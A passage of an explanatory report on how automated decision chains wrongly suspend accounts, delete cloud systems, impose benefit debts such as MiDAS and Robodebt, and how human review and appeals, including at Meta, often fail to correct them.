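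Users also disputed Google's assurance that a temporary suspension doesn't delete anything. Some said files and emails were missing when they regained access, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). If they are right, restoring an account doesn't always fully reverse the suspension.

### When the customer is a company

Businesses also rent computing and storage through online accounts, and an automated process can close those accounts just as abruptly. In 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members and A$135 billion in investments, lost a large part of its systems at Google Cloud, although no one had accused it of wrongdoing.

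In early 2023, Google staff left one setting blank when they used an internal tool to set up UniSuper's private cloud, a group of virtual machines reserved for one customer. The software filled in a default that nobody at Google knew about, a fixed term of one year, and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that customers get a notice before a deletion they have requested. UniSuper got no notice because it hadn't requested the deletion.

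As in Ibrahim Diallo's dismissal, software followed its rules and acted on a missing entry, and the only human involvement was leaving that entry out. Google had the right safeguard, a warning before deletion, but sent it only when a customer requested the deletion. Here an expiry date triggered the same irreversible deletion, so the customer got no warning.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that the outage began on 29 April and that members couldn't log in to their accounts until 15 May. Their savings were safe, but members couldn't see or manage them during the outage.

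UniSuper kept its system in two places in case one failed. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) explained that the deletion removed both copies. A second site protects against a fire or power cut at the first, but not against software deleting the subscription that both sites belong to.

The fund was saved by backups that the deletion didn't reach. UniSuper credits the backups it kept with another provider, and The Pragmatic Engineer credits only those. Google says that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived and helped. If so, keeping copies in a separate service was enough this time, and the distance between them hardly mattered. Google and UniSuper staff then worked around the clock for days to rebuild the rest.

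Google has since responded in a way that few individual customers can expect. It retired the internal tool, changed how the software schedules such deletions, and checked every other private cloud for the same problem. The chief executive of Google Cloud also publicly accepted that the mistake was Google's.

Backups within Google would have been less useful to Railway, a company that hosts other people's software and has 3 million users. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's main account, along with many others. According to Railway's own timeline in *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), engineers found the cause at 22:19 and regained access to the account by 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

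Lifting the suspension hadn't restarted anything. The disks, the machines and the network each had to be recovered separately. Meanwhile, the outage had spread to programs that Railway ran on its own hardware and at Amazon, because the directory that told incoming traffic where to find them was at Google. Those programs stayed reachable only until temporary copies of the directory expired. Later, Railway's recovering systems sent so many repeated requests to GitHub, a site for storing code, that they triggered an automatic limit, which blocked some users from logging in.

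During the outage, customers couldn't reach their database backups because that required Railway's dashboard or programming interface, and both were down. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) notes that Google hadn't publicly explained the suspension. Railway decided to keep Google only as a reserve and spread its databases across the other providers.

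Railway's experience shows why a backup in a separate Google service may not be safe enough. Such a backup can survive a deletion, as UniSuper's did, but an account suspension blocks access to everything in the account, including intact backups.

### Acting first, and how often the flag is wrong

Platforms have strong reasons to act on some flags before hearing from the account holder. An abuse image that stays online can spread to places where nobody can remove it, and a report may concern a child who is in danger now. A warning would also give an abuser time to destroy evidence. There are too many uploads for people to inspect each one. According to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022), Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts.

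Hijacking is also urgent, because a thief with access to a mailbox can reset the owner's other passwords within minutes. A hold period before locking the account would mainly benefit the thief. Some false positives are also unavoidable. As a forum user with moderating experience pointed out in reply to the Discord news, a system that never flags an innocent person will miss many guilty ones.

These arguments support quickly stopping the upload, locking the account and reporting the image, but not quickly deleting the account, since the lock already prevents further harm and a preserved account is better evidence than an erased one. Cutting off a phone number is harder to judge. An abuser could use the number to contact a child, but an innocent parent needs it to hear from the police. Once the police have ruled out a crime, the possible danger to a child is a much weaker reason to cut it off.

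YouTube has adopted a narrower response to suspected hijacking. It pauses uploads, live streams and changes to thumbnails and playlists, and may make recent videos private (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours*). If YouTube confirms the hijacking, the limits stay until the owner has secured the account. This prevents a thief from using the channel to broadcast a scam. A wrongly suspected owner typically loses a day of publishing, which may still be expensive if they had a sponsored broadcast that evening.

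It is difficult to establish how many people such measures wrongly affect. Google describes its quality controls for child abuse material in its help pages but gives no error rate there. After Dunnagan's case it called false positives rare, again without a figure. Even if only one in a thousand of the accounts Google disabled in 2021 belonged to someone innocent, that would be about 270 people. At one in a hundred, it would be about 2,700. The published totals don't show which rate is closer to the truth. Jon Callas, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought in 2022 that cases like Mark's might be more common than the few that had come to light.

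Whether wrongful bans are rare also depends on what they are compared with. Discord's 8,400 wrongful bans amount to about one in 24,000 of its monthly users. But as with the flags at Ruth Cole's bank, a flagged person is more concerned with the share of flags that are wrong, which could be far higher.

Discord came unusually close to revealing that share by accident. It counted accounts that the software had flagged and staff had then cleared, so the count gives the number of false positives over about two months. Without the bug, each account would have been paused briefly, and nobody outside the company would have heard about it. If Discord also published how many flags its staff upheld in the same period, anyone could work out how often a match was wrong.

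## What happens when a government runs the chain over thousands of people?

Discord's false positives could be counted only because of a bug, but benefit agencies leave a better record of their mistakes because auditors, courts and public inquiries can make them open their files. The two best-documented cases come from Michigan and Australia. In both, the software used rules written by people, not machine learning, and treated wages as if people earned them evenly over time.

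### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million computer system, to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

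MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers said they had paid. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic letters, or 14 if they used the post. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency.

Answering the multiple-choice form didn't necessarily help. Certain options produced a fraud finding even if the claimant also stated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS wasn't programmed to establish intent, which fraud requires.

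The software usually made its findings at night. It then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that sum. After 30 days without an appeal, it sent a demand for payment. If the person didn't pay, it had the federal and state tax authorities hand over the person's tax refunds, and if the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

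The rule for unanswered questionnaires was the weakest part of the process. Many people who received questionnaires had stopped collecting benefits long before, so they had little reason to check an old online account. Patti Jo Cahoo last collected benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account and emailed her to check it. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

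Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails. But honest people who have found work may ignore such emails about as often as dishonest people do. If so, silence is not evidence of fraud. (In the terms of Ruth Cole's case, the multiplier is 1.) The agency's consultants had suggested redesigning the form so that nobody would think answering was voluntary, but the new version didn't mention that failing to answer would count as fraud.

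Wage records caused a second problem. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits was decided week by week, so the agency spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Khadija Cole's notice listed wages of $733.45 and an overpayment of $362 for each of 13 weeks. The overpayments came to $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. A salaried worker might earn the same amount every week, but the notice would have looked the same if Cole had earned all the money in one of those weeks. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so her case doesn't prove that she owed nothing.

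Even people who were eligible for benefits and protested on time could lose money. Grant Bauserman received notices in December 2014 demanding $19,910 and protested in time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was open. In September, the agency decided that he had been eligible and had concealed nothing. It returned the money almost ten months after the first notice.

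Staff further along the chain couldn't have helped him. According to a later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the head of the overpayment collection unit had no power to stop a collection. When people called her unit to question a fraud finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy didn't allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

Corrections also got lost. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's fraud notices to an address she had left, and took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. Its letters kept coming back as undeliverable, including a new decision on her case that it posted in October 2016. Mendyk was supposed to keep her address current, and she conceded that she had reported a wrong amount, though by mistake. An honest mistake can lead to an overpayment, so it matters a great deal that the software couldn't distinguish mistakes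 from fraud.

### What the 85% counts

The state later reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed, 62,784 in all. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the result:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
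| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that makes roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. News reports often give 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The final count is better to use. It leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

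When the state reversed a finding, it usually concluded that the person had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to cheat. That still removed most of the debt, because a penalty of four times the overpayment makes up four-fifths of the bill and applies only if the person intended to cheat.

Other cases went wrong because quarterly wages had been spread across weeks. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 reviewed cases in which staff had taken some part, and attributes 72% of the reversals to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such a case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some people who really had worked while claiming benefits must therefore have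 had their fraud findings reversed, but in their cases too the agency had treated a quarterly total as proof of weekly earnings.

Human review may explain some of the gap between 85% and 44%, but the two groups of cases could also have differed from the start. The federal court also noted that staff could decide cases using the same "logic trees" as the software. An investigator who finds fraud because a questionnaire went unanswered is applying the same reasoning as the computer.

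### How Michigan stopped, and what it paid

The agency turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Its director said staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had earlier advised against the fraud rules and that the advice "went unheeded". In September the Department of Labor warned the director that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

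Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies found by a computer. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many of the some 44,000 reversals led to no refund because the agency had never collected the penalty. In the May 2017 review of staff-assisted cases, only 13% of the reversals led to a refund.

Compensation took longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of the settlement in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people had joined, out of almost 50,000 whose cases the state had reviewed. The lawyer for those who joined said they would all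 get back more than they had lost.

The federal case ended differently. By 2023 a court had refused to let it proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors, without finding that MiDAS had worked properly. It held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures in their own cases violated any clearly established law.

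The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised a replacement computer system by 2025. It planned only a partial launch for February 2026, according to its *UIA services, including MIWAM, will be unavailable Feb. 19-22* (2026).

### How an average creates a debt

Australia made a similar error with a bigger population and older records. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses their job. For the next 13 fortnights they earn nothing, draw benefits, and truthfully report no income each time. The tax office has only the yearly total of A$26,000, which is also correct.

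Averaging divides that total by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The person now appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone with no income gets the full A$600, while someone earning A$1,000 gets A$150. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, for a total debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

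Averaging does no harm if someone's pay is constant, but people on benefits are unusually likely to have casual, seasonal or interrupted work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who reported on the practice to a public inquiry, adds that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

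The Australian government used averaging in Robodebt, an automated debt-collection system, from July 2015 until November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, describes how software compared averaged tax data with the income that people had reported each fortnight, and wrote to anyone whose figures differed. They had to confirm or update their income by a set date. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system treated the averages as correct and issued a debt notice. The government could then take tax refunds or money from bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors, so people were involved at the end of the chain.

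In the letter, the government asked for payslips and bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier. A former waiter might have had to track down a restaurant that had closed. People who had worked several short jobs were the most likely to receive a false debt, and they also had the most employers to find.

The government used this method to unlawfully claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims were unlawful because an average alone couldn't establish a debt. Some of these people had been overpaid, and the government argued that this was true of four of the six who brought the case. About 202,000 others in the class action had debts that officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. So the system did lead officials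 to real overpayments, but it couldn't distinguish them from the false ones that averaging produced.

### Twenty-nine warnings

Some Australians challenged their debts, and the tribunal that heard appeals often agreed with them. By 30 May 2017, it had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither changed the system nor took the question to a court, whose ruling could have settled it for everyone. It kept using averaging for another two and a half years, until it conceded a test case in November 2019.

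Scale changes what an appeal can achieve. In Michigan or at Ruth Cole's bank, someone could at least hope that removing a wrong flag would end the matter. With Robodebt, the error was in the rule, so a successful appeal removed one debt but didn't stop the next batch of letters.

Bernard Murphy, the judge in the 2021 case, called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and quoted the saying that one should usually blame a stuff-up rather than a conspiracy.

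A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, then heard from 115 witnesses and took a harsher view in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes her conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She found what appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving the deliberate misuse of official power. She also criticised the former prime minister Scott Morrison for failing to look properly into averaging when he was the responsible minister. In a sealed chapter, she recommended referring several people for prosecution.

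The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of which deal with the chain itself. It recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection, and let independent experts examine its automated rules. It also recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions that raise a significant legal problem and refer them to senior officials. Had the agency done this in 2017, those officials would have received 29 such decisions.

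In 2020 the government announced that it would refund what it had collected and cancel the unpaid debts. In 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million, largely as a substitute for interest. Lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, averaging A$3,800 each, and puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. People who asked for a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments won't start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

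In this report's terms, taking the money was therefore a compensable step, and many people were probably compensated fairly well for it. The scheme also had effects that no payment can undo. At the hearing, the judge thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices.

### A missing return flight

The British tax authority, HMRC, pays child benefit, which parents generally lose if they move abroad. In 2025 it used Home Office travel records to look for parents who had left, and stopped payments to about 23,500 families.

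The records could show a flight out but no return, even when a family had come home. Some families from Northern Ireland, for example, had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, where British border systems don't record them. The records could also include trips that families had booked but never taken. The process still treated a missing return as a sign that the family had stayed abroad. Thousands of the families turned out to be living in Britain.

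HMRC could have spotted many of these errors without contacting anybody. Employers report wages to HMRC, so its own records showed that many of the supposed emigrants still had jobs in Britain. It had checked the travel data against these payroll records in an earlier trial, but dropped that check when it expanded the exercise. After press reports in the autumn, HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and began giving families a month to reply before it stopped their payments.

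The payroll check is a good example of an independent check, because a gap in border records doesn't cause a gap in wages. But it can't clear a parent who has no job, so the month to reply matters more for those families.

### Listed as dead

The US Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, receives about three million death reports a year from states, funeral homes, relatives and others. If somebody mistypes one digit of a Social Security number, the report may end a living person's pension.

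The agency shares its death data with other public bodies, and banks and credit bureaus also use versions of it. A bank that receives the flag may freeze the account. The Treasury can also ask the bank to return payments made after the supposed date of death, so the person may lose past income as well as future income. A credit bureau may mark their file as deceased, and a lender's software then rejects their applications. A person often makes the first mistake, and ordinary data transfers spread it without any machine learning.

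In March 2025 the agency said that fewer than one in 300 death reports are wrong and need correcting. With three million reports a year, that could mean up to 10,000 people, or about 27 a day. The agency's rate can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

Proving that one is alive is comparatively easy. The person takes identification to a local office, where staff correct the record and provide a letter to show to banks, doctors and others. The person has to pass on the correction themselves because, as with Ruth Cole's flag, correcting the first record leaves the copies unchanged. By then, the bank may have sent back a pension payment and bounced the rent.

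### Who had to prove what

In all four cases the agency began with a gap or a mismatch in its data, and left it to the person to explain.

| Case | What the agency had | What the person had to show | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Wages that didn't match, or an unanswered form | Their earnings week by week, and that any mistake was honest | 22 months |
| Robodebt | A yearly income divided evenly | Their earnings in each fortnight, often years earlier | 52 months |
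| HMRC | A trip abroad with no recorded return | That the family still lived in Britain | Part of 2025 |
| US death records | A report with their number on it | That they were alive | Continuing, with each error lasting until someone reports it |

An agency can defend asking the claimant first, because people usually know more about their own work and travel than the agency does. An agency that had to prove every hour of work before questioning a payment would also recover very little. These reasons justify sending a letter, but not treating a missing reply as a confession or taking money while a reply is still unread, as happened to Bauserman.

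The burden of proof was also heavier for some people than for others. Someone wrongly recorded as dead can settle the matter by turning up, and a parent can show a school letter. But someone who worked casual shifts four years ago may have no record of which fortnight those shifts fell in, even though they reported them correctly at the time. The agency could usually find out more easily because it had legal powers to demand records from employers.

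How long each error lasted did not depend on how hard it was to see. Robodebt ran the longest, although anybody could have worked out on paper that an average gives the wrong result for someone who worked only half the year. By the end of 2016 it was under heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and the tribunal's rulings were accumulating. HMRC's mistake was harder to uncover because each family knew only about its own holiday, yet the authority changed course within weeks of the press reports. Michigan's agency stopped after its staff complained, though not after its lawyer did. In all three cases somebody had to change the rule itself, which the Australians who kept winning their individual appeals had no power to do.

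## Why do human review and appeals so often fail to stop the chain?

The Australians who beat Robodebt at a tribunal at least had a reviewer who understood the error and could cancel their debt. Many people in the earlier cases never reached such a reviewer. Some reviewers see only the same wrong data the software used, and others have better evidence but trust the software's result. Some lack the time or authority to overrule it, or get the case only after the harm has happened. Sometimes the reviewer decides correctly, but the decision never reaches the system that acted.

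### Five places to fail

The support supervisor whom Ibrahim Diallo's director consulted had only the wrong record to go by, so more time or authority wouldn't have helped. By contrast, when a judge released Lamonte Mims, evidence of Mims's earlier jail sentence should have been in the same packet as the score calculated without it.

The head of Michigan's overpayment collection unit may have heard from many people with a good case, but had no power to stop a collection. Grant Bauserman won his dispute with the same agency three months after it had taken his tax refund. Discord's staff correctly cleared thousands of users, yet those users stayed banned.

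These weaknesses compound because a reviewer must meet five conditions to stop an error: have the right data, weigh it properly, have the time and power to act, act before the harm occurs, and get the correction to the system that needs it. If each condition holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others, review stops only 33% of errors (0.8⁵). Training every reviewer to weigh data perfectly would raise this to only 41%, because the other four conditions would still fail as often.

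### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong scores on the job. When someone phones the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to have a social worker investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing call workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score comes from two statistical models trained on past cases, but a person still makes every decision.

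One model estimates how likely the authorities are to place a child outside the home, and the other estimates how likely they are to receive another call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

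The fault was in the data the models received. Some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a larger number or a "yes", so a family with a long history could look like one without any. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*) later recalculated the scores and found that most of those workers had seen were right or nearly right. The study covers 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

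The workers clearly used the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after they had it, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they didn't always follow the tool, and investigated only 66% of the cases their screens labeled mandatory.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had gone by the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

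The social workers' findings on their visits suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigations in the same range of displayed scores, they opened a child welfare case after more than half of those where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers did much less to correct scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with the label. Workers turned down about a third of labelled cases anyway, so the other 43% weren't all errors they had caught. Below the highest scores, overestimates made no clear difference to what workers did. Human review therefore gave only modest protection to families that the fault made look dangerous.

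One likely reason is that a worker who overlooks a child in danger has far more to regret than one who orders an unnecessary visit. In other jobs, the imbalance can run the other way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

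The researchers also discussed with county staff why the workers had done so well. The workers had heard the call themselves. They could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the models received zeros, and they had time to look. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The researchers couldn't test which of these mattered most, or whether people hired later would do as well.

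The tool showed workers no reasons for its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the underlying data might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have convinced them they didn't need to open the original records. In practice, the workers seem to have corrected many wrong scores without realising that the tool was broken.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all these policies assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research shows people can't.

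In one study that Green cites, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Other studies found that automation bias persists even after training and instructions to check the system. Explaining the algorithm's output doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong advice more. When people overrule an algorithm, they often make the outcome worse. American judges, for example, have frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

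Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, but also mentions a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss court. Statistical models often make such predictions better than people do, so overruling one on a hunch usually reduces accuracy. Court records, however, could settle whether Mims had served a jail sentence. Reviewers who are bad at improving sound scores can still be good at noticing when a score rests on false information.

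Reviewers can still do badly when the question is factual. The London officers, for example, did badly at judging whether two pictures showed the same person. They were looking at the same faces the software had already compared, whereas the Allegheny workers had a phone call and a second set of records.

Green's other argument is about blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief and representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green grants that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put such a system into use.

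When a human reviewer's role is mostly nominal, it is easier for an agency to credit the software when things go well and blame the employee when they don't. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, but doesn't propose letting the software decide without them. That requirement seems reasonable, and Allegheny County could have partly met it for scores that were too low, but hardly at all for scores that were too high.

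This evidence is from 2022 or earlier, before organisations could have a language model write a fluent justification for each decision. If simpler explanations made people trust wrong advice, fluent ones may too, but we can't tell from the older experiments how strong the effect would be.

Green also points to the old problem that organisations usually adopt software because it does a task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. As software improves, the remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to see.

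### "You cannot request another review"

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says that its moderation software has already overtaken its staff. In March 2026 it announced that AI would do more of its rule enforcement. It also introduced an AI support assistant that typically answers in under five seconds. But Meta (2026) promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

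That same month, Camille Hanson woke to a notice that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Constantin (2026) relays the story from the New York Times in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception but, according to Notebookcheck, never told her which post was the problem. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

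Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), she says she could reach only AI chatbots, which couldn't resolve the matter. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing a CBC report, adds that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

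A rejection within minutes leaves little time for a careful review, though a person may still have looked at the case. Hanson's week-long wait doesn't prove that anyone reviewed hers. Both women also faced a problem that a human reviewer wouldn't remove, which is that users can't supply the fact that would show the decision was wrong if Meta doesn't identify the post or the rule.

In another of the Times's cases, that fact was outside the account. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. If they posted the material, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would have found a real violation and upheld the ban. Rodney sent in identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper stepped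 in.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times asked about. This is a fair defence of the new software, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed, since a working appeals process should catch a wrong ban whichever tool imposed it.

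### What the Oversight Board found

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. The Board upheld the ban, which was clearly justified because the account's owner had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But the Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* also criticises how Meta handles banned accounts in general.

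The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Some couldn't appeal, and others had their appeals fail "within moments of submission". The Board calls these reports anecdotal. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common such bans are, but hundreds of similar complaints suggest a recurring fault.

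According to the Oversight Board, an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. This is the same problem Diallo had with the support supervisor, except that here a program does the review. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases. It accepts that AI could make reviews more accurate. A second program could catch some errors if it also received the user's explanation and, for someone like Rodney, the evidence of a hijacking.

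The Board also found weaknesses in the process before an appeal begins. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It can stop a user from broadcasting live, a feature open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, but the next penalty is a permanent ban. Without a milder penalty in between, a mistaken decision does more damage and the appeal matters more.

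Review had also failed the journalist. Meta looked at the threats against her only after she complained to employees she knew, and the Board notes that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Rodney, too, got his accounts back through a newspaper. If a company restores accounts mainly when a reporter or an employee asks, it has people who can correct its errors, but its ordinary appeals don't reach them.

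The decision doesn't oblige Meta to change its appeals process. The Oversight Board treated the case as a pilot and issued guiding principles instead of formal recommendations. Under its current charter, the Board can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts. Meta welcomed the decision, pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban, and said it would review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

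Regulators may have more leverage. The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reported on 3 December that Meta had committed to communicating better with Canadians locked out of their accounts. This would help someone like Ault find out what she is accused of doing, but it wouldn't necessarily give her a reviewer who could undo the ban.

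### What a reversal rate can hide

The reversal rate on appeal is not a safe measure of how accurate a company's decisions are, though the company may cite a low rate as proof of accuracy and its critics may cite a high one as proof of the opposite. Suppose a platform closes 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them (10%) wrongly. When appealing is easy, 600 of the innocent owners and 1,800 of the guilty ones appeal. Careful reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong closures they see and mistakenly reverse 5% of the right ones.

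| Appeals process | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Innocent owners still banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find, careful reviewers | 2,400 | 510 | 21% | 580 |
| Easy to find, same software decides again | 2,400 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Hard to find (a tenth as many appeals), careful reviewers | 240 | 51 | 21% | 958 |

The error rate is 10% in every row. The platform with a 0% reversal rate has the worst process because its software repeats every mistake, though the rate looks perfect. The other two platforms have the same reversal rate, but one helps 420 innocent people and the other helps 42.

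An appeals figure also leaves out everyone who never appeals, whether guilty or innocent. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram user who didn't contest the ban on their account, which had fascist leaders in its profile picture. The driver Ryan Cope also didn't dispute his dismissal by Amazon.

Michigan's 85% reversal rate for fraud findings made by computer alone is more informative than most, because the state reviewed every such finding that nobody had appealed. But the rate depends on the rule the reviewers followed, which in wage-averaging cases put the burden of proof on the employer. Reviewers would have reversed fewer findings from the same files if the rule had put that burden on the claimant.

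Relative figures are even harder to interpret. Meta's "13% fewer mistakes" could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%, and Constantin doesn't report who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta says in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its relative success rate in recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada. That could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%, and someone like Rodney would have a much better chance of recovering his account in the second case.

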